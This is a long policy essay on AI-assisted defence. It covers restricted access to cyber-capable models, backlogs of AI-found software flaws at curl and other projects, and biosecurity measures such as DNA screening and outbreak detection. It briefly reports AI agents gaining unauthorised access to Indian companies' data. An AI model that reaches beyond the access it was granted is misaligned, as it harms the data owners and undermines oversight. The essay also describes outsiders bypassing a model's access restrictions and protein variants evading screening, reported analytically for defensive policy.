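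The order also called for giving state and local authorities wider access to AI security tools and for creating a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and makers of open-source software take part. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software to screen and organise reports of flaws.

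Gold Eagle prioritizes flaws more than it selects users. If five companies use AI to find the same flaw, a clearinghouse could combine their reports and tell the maintainer about urgent flaws first. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share what it finds.

Companies have reason to hesitate because a government may want to use an unrepaired flaw against its adversaries. According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". If so, the US government was using a model for attack that Anthropic had restricted so that defenders could use it first. Buterin's design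 rule is meant to avoid arrangements like this.

The government can also take access away. According to a notice from Anthropic, it issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension was temporary. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that by 25 August, Anthropic was expanding defenders' access to Mythos 5 through security companies. Still, a hospital whose weekly checks relied on either hosted model would have had to stop them or quickly find a substitute. Defenders who depend on hosted models should keep an alternative ready, perhaps an open-weight model on their own computers.

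### Defenders who were left out

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology companies. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in the developers' programmes. Developers also lack the government's classified information about who is planning attacks, so they may not know which defenders need help most urgently. IAPS wants government programmes to fill these gaps. Another proposal, published in War on the Rocks, would give qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors logged and auditable access, which they could get faster during a major incident.

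Anthropic's June expansion and OpenAI's September offer both responded to part of this problem. But the Lawfare article had earlier criticised both companies for having no concrete plan to turn model access into stronger defences at the organisations that need them most, and that criticism still applies. A bank can assign staff to complete the application, set up secure accounts and check the model's reports, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program on weekends may have to do all of that alone. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source developers provides more credits, which reduce the cost of using the model but not the time this work takes.

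Jaya Baloo, a security executive at Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access can widen the gap between rich organisations and everyone else. Anthropic's rules give her argument some support. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access however skilled they are, and a small testing firm must usually have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. These rules make it harder for criminals to pose as a testing company, but they also exclude some honest newcomers.

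Foreign defenders can face further obstacles, both in getting approval and in trusting the supplier. Because the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, a power company in another country may need that government's goodwill to test its own grid with the fewest restrictions. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was a candidate for Mythos in June but received it only later. It has since run only small experiments, because it doesn't want to send sensitive data to a model on someone else's servers. It had also recently revealed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian companies' data, and The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

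### How well the restrictions held

A small group of outsiders on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group included a contractor for Anthropic and guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices, according to Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two weeks later, the group was still using the model. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had got access before CISA, one of the agencies responsible for protecting American networks.

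The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The group also used the model that Anthropic was hosting, which is less serious than stealing a copy.

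David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That is plausible, but a break-in by hobbyists is weak evidence for his further inference that China must already have the model. The case does show that more people could leak access than the number of approved organisations suggests. Anthropic's later limits of 75 and 25 users address this directly, as does its rule that organisations must replace access keys at least every seven days.

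Misuse by approved users is harder for outsiders to assess because the developers monitor it themselves, and because an approved tester who attacks a company without permission may look much like one who has permission. Regular audits from outside the developer could help. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like it, but the US government now helps Anthropic review the most sensitive applications.

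The head start also shrank because the developers widened access. In April, Mythos was available to about 50 organisations. Six months later, anyone with a paid account could apply for a version with the Defense Access safeguards and expect an answer in about two days. This change let in many more defenders while withholding most attack capabilities, so the arrangement is closer to IAPS's Manage Access than to Deny by Default.

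Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made a similar jump in April. If open-weight models lag by the four to seven months AISI estimates, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November, though a jump this large may take them longer.

By November, some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their complaints don't measure the disadvantage, but the problem is real. Once criminals have an unrestricted tool that is good enough for a given job, refusing to help an unapproved defender with the same job mostly hurts the defender. Developers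 could reduce this harm by regularly comparing what they block with what the best open-weight models can do, and lifting blocks that no longer delay attackers.

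## What happened to the software flaws that AI found

Most companies with early access to AI models don't publish what happened to the flaws they found. Anthropic publishes figures for one part of its work, its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects using Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

### From a candidate to an installed patch

A finding starts as a candidate, which is a crash or suspected flaw that a model has reported but nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and, if it is real, writes a report. Under coordinated disclosure, the report goes privately to the project's maintainers, who get time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes the details. The maintainers may acknowledge the report by replying, and may release a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install.

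The table compares Anthropic's first counts, published on 22 May (Anthropic, 2026), with its 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026), which was still the latest on 21 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
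| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count | – |

Some of the growth in candidates may be because the May figures covered only Mythos Preview, while the November figures also include other Claude models. Even so, models produced candidates more than three times as fast as people reviewed them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's human capacity to validate findings is the bottleneck.

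A finding doesn't have to pass through every stage. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings. The other 1,862 went through the outside firms, which had judged 6,009 findings valid. The valid findings that weren't sent to maintainers include flaws that somebody had already reported, flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, and flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

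These counts leave out the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. That figure can't be added to the open-source counts because it covers different software and only serious flaws. Outsiders also can't check whether those flaws were patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public record.

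### The backlog

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. The number of reports not known to have led to a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If maintainers kept patching at the same rate and Anthropic sent them nothing more, they would need nearly four years to clear that backlog.

The queue of unreported candidates is even longer. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then. He warned in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that attackers might find some of the flaws first. At the average pace since May, reporting the remaining 32,879 candidates would take more than four years, though many won't be worth reporting.

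The backlog of 4,458 reports overstates the danger. The unreviewed reports may contain false positives, and many of the flaws are minor. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for such fixes and probably misses some. VulnCheck's counts also suggest that more than half of the reports went out after early September, so their maintainers had less than two months to respond. The share of reports with a known patch doubled over the period, from 6% to 12%, which is close to the lower repair rate in the earlier example of 1,000 flaws.

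Duplicates are another problem. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings repeated other Anthropic findings, and the company stopped counting these duplicates in November. By early October, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). A month later it counted 3,225. Removing duplicates makes the backlog figure more accurate, but maintainers had already spent time reading them.

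The backlog also understates the danger, because a patch protects only the people who install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Linux that an Anthropic researcher reported. Linux developers released a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable and were working on fixes. A hospital that promptly installed every update to either version could still have been exposed two weeks after the official patch. Meanwhile, one security researcher had found about 2.1 million servers using the feature that made an attack possible, and had seen somebody scanning the internet for what looked like this flaw.

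### Mozilla and curl

Organisations that own their code can fix it much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two releases earlier. Mozilla pays developers to work on Firefox, decides when to release a new version and can update most users' browsers automatically.

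Paying customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model without restricted access. Open-source fixes have been slower, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Nobody has published how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so some of the difference may be because they were easier to fix.

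In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them by then. The average presumably covers only completed patches, which would leave out the slow ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

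A small team maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that a huge number of devices and programs use. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was spending almost all his days on security reports. He wrote in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that for each report, the team has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and write a public advisory. The backlog grows if the team doesn't keep up, and he found that this takes a mental toll.

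The curl team stopped accepting security reports for all of July. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and work on features again. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no company signed up for a support contract out of concern. This suggests that companies relying on curl either weren't worried or expected someone else to pay.

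In September, Anthropic's scanner found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to take control of a program uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours on 15 September, brought its next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. Stenberg praised the report. The case shows that AI scanning can find important flaws even in code that many people have examined for almost thirty years.

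The scanner's next batch was much less useful. On 5 November, it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real effect on security, and three weren't bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and following the model's advice would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

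Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that the harder problem now is a high volume of mostly accurate ones, which he doesn't regard as "slop" (worthless AI output). The team can't ignore them, because a few describe real vulnerabilities. But if most describe mistakes that no user has ever encountered, handling them takes the maintainers' time away from more important repairs.

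### Whether maintainers fixed 217 flaws or 629

On 9 November, VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment of Glasswing, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In it, Garrity counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, which looked to him like "a staggering failure". He also wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since early September while adding almost 12,000 findings.

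Garrity took the figure of 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists the findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure deadline for a finding passes. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. He described all 7,349 entries as "made public", but many of them contain almost no information about the flaw.

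Anthropic's figure of 629 comes from its summary counts, which include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Cornelißen compared the two sources and concluded that the 217 fixes in the ledger are part of the 629. The other 412 may be patched flaws whose details Anthropic hasn't published yet, since its policy has been to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing details. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation.

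The same gap existed in September, when the summary showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers patched another 208 flaws over the next two months by the summary's count, compared with 15 by the ledger's. The ledger's later total of 217 also looks too low because VulnCheck found 442 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, that it could attribute to Anthropic, and a flaw's entry usually appears at about the time of its fix. The summary's figure of 629 is probably the better estimate, though outsiders can't check all of it.

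Other parts of the criticism are better supported. Duplicates and withdrawn findings make up 28% of the ledger's entries. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. The figure measures how often the firms could confirm a flaw, not how often a report was useful to a maintainer.

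VulnCheck also used curl's early verdicts to question that percentage. Of the 34 reports then public, out of 45, the curl team had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Its final verdict on all 45 was worse. But these reports came from the scanner, which sends findings without outside review, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the reviewed findings are. Honest assessments can also differ, as 36 of the 45 reports described real bugs that the curl team didn't consider vulnerabilities.

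The same disagreement affects severity ratings. In September, Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms agree with Claude far more often, giving the same rating in 88% of the cases they reviewed. Anthropic says that many projects have their own rules for rating severity, which Claude can't see. A maintainer who sorts reports by Claude's rating could therefore get a very long list of urgent work.

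Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine published its article on VulnCheck's analysis. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells help deciding which flaws matter. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), objecting that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users, so outsiders may have to wait months to test Anthropic's claims.

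### How fixes and deadlines can help attackers

Whoever finds a software flaw usually gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic will shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others from 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that the 90-day limit was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that this assumption no longer holds.

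There is some evidence that a secret flaw may not stay secret for 90 days when many people are searching the same code. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Hackaday describes a test in October in which OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for flaws. For about $1.2 million, the model found 2,300 candidates and produced 948 working attacks that would let an ordinary user take full control of a desktop computer. During the ten days of the test, other contributors patched more than 100 other flaws of this kind, and people were publicly discussing about 300 more.

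A shorter deadline helps if it makes maintainers act sooner or lets users protect themselves by switching off a vulnerable feature. But it doesn't give maintainers more time or staff. The curl team treated its September flaw as urgent and still took 29 days to release a fix, almost the whole new limit. A less experienced team might miss the deadline, and attackers would then learn about a flaw that users couldn't yet patch.

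Anthropic will agree to a longer disclosure timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and it intends to include a patch or temporary protection with its reports where possible. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. But Anthropic holds serious reports that have passed the old 90-day limit, and it is giving the maintainers 30 more days before publishing them. Some of these flaws may remain unfixed because maintainers are careless and others because they are overworked, but publication puts users at risk either way.

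Attackers can learn where to look even from a successful repair, as the earlier study of Firefox patches showed. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers immediately use AI to search for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start, so that more people can help assess and fix them. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws. The most serious flaws stay private until a fix is ready.

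### Known attacks

Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws in these programmes. By 9 November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it attributed to Anthropic. One, in the publishing software Ghost, let people read a site's database without logging in. More generally, Garrity said in an August interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of catalogued flaws had risen sharply but the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing from year to year.

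These figures could soon be out of date. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks using the Linux flaw by early November, but warned that this can change within a day. Outages in mid-November disrupted systems in aviation, banking and government. Help Net Security's *Anaconda Vulnerability Remediation tests Python security fixes in customer environments* (2026) mentions reports that AI-assisted attacks were partly to blame, but it is weak evidence about the cause because it announces a commercial repair service and doesn't identify the flaws involved.

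A low number of known attacks also has several possible explanations. Maintainers may have fixed the dangerous flaws in time, attackers may never have wanted most of them, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. The figures can't show which explanation is right or how many attacks the repairs prevented. That would require knowing which of the 629 patched flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Researchers could make a rough estimate by comparing projects that received scans early with similar projects that received them later. But attacks on any one project are rare, so the comparison would need many projects and several years of records.

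### Attempts to add repair capacity

Anthropic's main response to its review bottleneck is OSS Scanner, the service that found curl's September flaw. Since October, maintainers of important open-source projects have been able to apply for regular free scans and receive the results without waiting for human review. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 of 97 findings passed a check, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. As curl's results showed, a finding can pass such a check and still not be what a maintainer would call a vulnerability.

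The scanner removes a delay on Anthropic's side by having maintainers check the findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the scanner for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible advice, but it means the service does little for overloaded projects, which may have the most unrepaired flaws.

Other programmes provide people or money. In June, the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI began pairing professional engineers with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 public bug reports to 19 projects. Maintainers still had to review the proposed changes, and the figure doesn't show how many they accepted, so the rate of about nine a day isn't directly comparable to the three patches a day that followed Anthropic's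 reports.

In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws. The Atlantic Council calls such commitments a genuine start. Grants, unlike credits, can pay for maintainers' time. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic's $35 million credit fund will also support designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Such designs could reduce future reports, which faster patching alone can't do.

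Better preparation can also reduce the work. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans in which each project first agreed on a threat model, a document setting out which attacks the software is meant to resist. The scans cost about a fifth less because the AI did less work rediscovering deliberate design choices, and maintainers saw fewer findings they would have dismissed. If curl's reports had followed such a document closely, they might have presented many of the 36 ordinary bugs as bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

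Careful checking before a report goes out also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project, which checks every finding and includes a demonstration of the flaw in each report. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are his own, and the findings may have been easier to fix than Anthropic's. But the result suggests that sending fewer, better-checked reports could lead to more repairs per hour of maintainers' time.

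None of this helps an organisation that can't install the new version of a program because its other software depends on the old one. Anaconda, which distributes software written in Python, has started a paid service for these organisations. It adapts fixes to the versions they already use and tests them against each customer's systems before delivery. Organisations that can't afford the service may have to choose between leaving a flaw unfixed and risking a breakdown by updating.

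## What slows AI-enabled defences against biological threats

Biological defences take time partly because cells must grow, volunteers must develop immunity and factories must fill vials. Money therefore helps less here than with software repairs, where paying for more maintainers could clear much of the backlog. Screening is meant to stop attackers from buying dangerous DNA. If it fails, or if an outbreak is natural, early detection gives warning, masks and clean air slow the spread, and vaccines and treatments arrive later. Forethought lists screening and outbreak detection among the AI applications most worth bringing forward.

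### Screening software and redesigned proteins

Most screening software compares an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the order resembles one, the supplier looks into the customer before deciding whether to make it. AI weakens this method because a protein-design model can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, although the protein may still do the same job.

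In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI tools to rewrite proteins of concern and tested whether several screening tools could detect the new versions. Some couldn't do so reliably. Thousands of variants went undetected, according to Microsoft's page for the paper published in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The toolmakers wrote and deployed updates during the project, after which the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated as more likely to work like the original proteins.

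About 3% of the most worrying variants still passed screening. Nobody knows how many of those would have been dangerous, because the researchers assessed them only by computer. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* criticises this reliance on computer predictions and proposes laboratory tests on harmless proteins, since making the dangerous ones would create the hazard that screening is meant to prevent.

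The project is still one of the better examples of a defence arriving in time, because the toolmakers updated their products before the researchers described the weakness publicly. The 97% figure also means that someone who kept trying would set off far more alarms than they avoided, but this protects people only if suppliers report the alarms and someone investigates them.

AI could also improve screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes judging a sequence by what it would do rather than by what it resembles. The number of possible proteins is vast, but those that work must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. The proposal would start with toxins, the easiest case, and leave more complicated features of pathogens for later. It is still a research plan, and suppliers would need the method to produce few false alarms, since each one delays an honest customer.

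Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. They also think that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because laboratories have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces. They say their employer, the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, would give screening a lower priority if technical changes made it less reliable than they had hoped.

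### Who has to screen

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that chemists synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and that private organisations had developed screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s. Two decades later, no American law requires every supplier to use such software, and better AI models can't fix that.

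In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, argues that voluntary screening isn't enough. He writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order.

The US government has tried to use its research budget to change these incentives. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a rule from April 2024 that made recipients of federal life-sciences money buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will be fully in force in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

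The new policy is much stricter than the old one, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Recipients of federal money must now buy from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will stage simulated attacks to test the software and the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately, for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

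The policy also requires new benchtop DNA machines to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, no one works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

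Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money need not comply with the policy. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worries about very short orders and about purchases divided among suppliers, since no supplier would see the whole purchase. He still welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder.

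A Senate bill, S. 3741, would go further by having the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a June letter calling for such a law, along with leaders of DNA manufacturers. Most of the cost would fall on the DNA suppliers, so their support is more telling than that of the AI companies, though responsible suppliers would benefit from a law that stopped competitors from undercutting them.

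Europe has less in force. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the European Commission has included screening in biotechnology legislation, but a Commission proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and member governments adopt it. The guidance Britain published in October 2024 was voluntary.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American screening rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. This incentive would be strongest for companies that sell a lot to the United States. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their AI talks.

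Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of providers to be screening both orders and customers by 2030. At exactly 80%, an attacker who chose a provider at random would face screening four times out of five, but one who knew which providers didn't screen could always avoid it. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies that keep attackers unsure which providers screen. Such policies will be hard to combine with certification, because honest researchers have to know which providers they can use.

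### Detecting an outbreak early

Most tests detect one known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. It produces an enormous number of short fragments, mostly from bacteria and people. AI could help identify unfamiliar fragments that probably come from a virus, find signs that somebody engineered them, or detect that they are becoming more common in several cities at once.

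Many health agencies began tracking particular viruses in sewage during the Covid pandemic. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample is less established and happens mostly in pilots and research projects. Hospitals also use it for some seriously ill patients when ordinary tests find nothing.

Cost is one obstacle, because finding a new virus while it is still rare takes more sequencing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one genetic fragment in ten million comes from the virus when 1% of a city is infected, and that analysts need 100 such fragments before they trust the result. They would have to read a billion fragments from each sample, or ten billion to find the virus when only 0.1% of the city is infected. If infections double every week, this tenfold increase in sequencing gives them about 23 days' more warning.

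A better model could provide some of this warning without the cost of extra sequencing. If it could identify the virus from 25 fragments instead of 100, the agency would gain two weeks. But no model can find a virus that isn't in the sample. Sewage samples cover only the people who use the sampled sewers, so a virus could spread for weeks in a city that nobody monitors. The warning also comes a week later if a sample takes a week to reach the laboratory and be sequenced.

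False alarms can slow the response to a real outbreak. A monitoring network that took daily samples at 200 sites would process 73,000 a year. If its software wrongly raised the alarm for one sample in a thousand, the agency running it would have 73 false alarms a year, while a new pandemic virus might appear once a decade or less often. A government could not close airports after every alarm, so the agency would have to confirm each one with a second sample or a different test, which would use up some of the time gained by early detection. AI could reduce the number of false alarms, but developers have few real examples of new pandemics to train it on.

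Early detection also has no obvious buyer, because nobody can charge for preventing an outbreak the way a hospital charges for diagnosing a patient. People all over the world benefit when a city reports a new virus, but the city itself may face travel bans and lose trade.

Governments could solve this by paying for sequencing at fixed sites every year, much as they pay for weather stations. They could also add surveillance to tests that hospitals already run for patients, which would share the cost but miss people who never go to hospital. In either case, somebody has to be ready to act on a warning, because three extra weeks of notice are of little use if officials spend them arguing about whether the threat is real.

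### Vaccines in 100 days

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, set the best-known target for speed. Its 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The development of Moderna's Covid vaccine, one of the fastest ever, shows which steps take the most time.

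| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the genome's release |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists release the virus's genome | 11 January | 0 |
| Moderna settles on the vaccine's sequence | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer gets a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| Final-stage trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| US regulators authorise emergency use | 18 December | 342 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so an AI system that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Scientists already knew which part of the virus to target because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses, so AI might save much more time with an unfamiliar virus.

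The trial is much harder to shorten. Moderna gave two doses 28 days apart and counted infections only from 14 days after the second, so 42 days passed before a volunteer's infection could count. That is almost half of CEPI's target. Researchers can recruit volunteers faster, and AI might help them choose places where the disease is spreading, but neither would shorten the time the immune system takes to respond to the vaccine.

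CEPI's plan therefore depends on doing much of the work before an outbreak. Developers would make prototype vaccines for families of viruses, test their safety, and keep trial sites and factories ready. When a new virus from one of these families appeared, they would adapt the prototype. AI can help more at this stage than during an outbreak, for example by designing a vaccine that works against many related viruses. Funders can also start this work now, before a pandemic in which slow experiments would mean more deaths.

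Regulators would have to cooperate. They already approve yearly updates to flu vaccines without requiring a new trial that counts infections each time, and they could agree in advance on what evidence would let them approve an adapted prototype vaccine in a similar way. However, a prototype for the wrong virus family would be little help. Regulators would also have good reason to be cautious about a vaccine for billions of healthy people.

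The next delay is manufacture. Governments can shorten it by paying for doses before trials finish, as Operation Warp Speed showed, but a factory must still grow or synthesise the ingredients, check each batch and fill the vials. CEPI's 100 days end when large-scale manufacture can begin, before most people have had a dose. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time, so even a vaccine that met the target would need other defences to hold the outbreak back.

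New treatments face many of the same delays, but existing drugs can be repurposed much faster. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient in March 2020 and announced in June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. AI could suggest which existing drugs to test, but the British result came quickly because many hospitals joined one simple trial. Other countries could prepare such a network now without new AI.

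### Masks and clean air

Respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air), ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps can work against an airborne virus before anyone has identified it. An attacker would struggle to redesign a virus with AI to evade them, because a filter catches particles regardless of the virus's genes. These measures don't help against diseases that spread by other routes, such as contaminated food.

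AI adds little to efforts to clean indoor air. It could help engineers model how air moves through a school, or increase ventilation when a room is full, but companies already sell most of the equipment. Public buildings lack it mainly because of the cost. A landlord who installs better filters pays for them, while the tenants and everyone they meet benefit. In 2023, ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but building owners don't have to follow it unless lawmakers put it into a building code.

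Respirators are easier to provide in advance. At an assumed price of $40 each, reusable respirators for ten million essential workers would cost $400 million, plus storage, fitting and replacement filters. If officials waited until an outbreak began, they would have to compete with other countries for the same factories' output. Gronvall also sees screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too.

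### Which delays people can remove

The table sorts the obstacles by what might remove them. The entries are judgements about where the next improvement could come from.

| Defence | What money could do | What rules could do | What better models could do | What stays physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Pay for NIST's tests and replace old machines | Cover private buyers and every supplier | Recognise dangerous functions | Very little |
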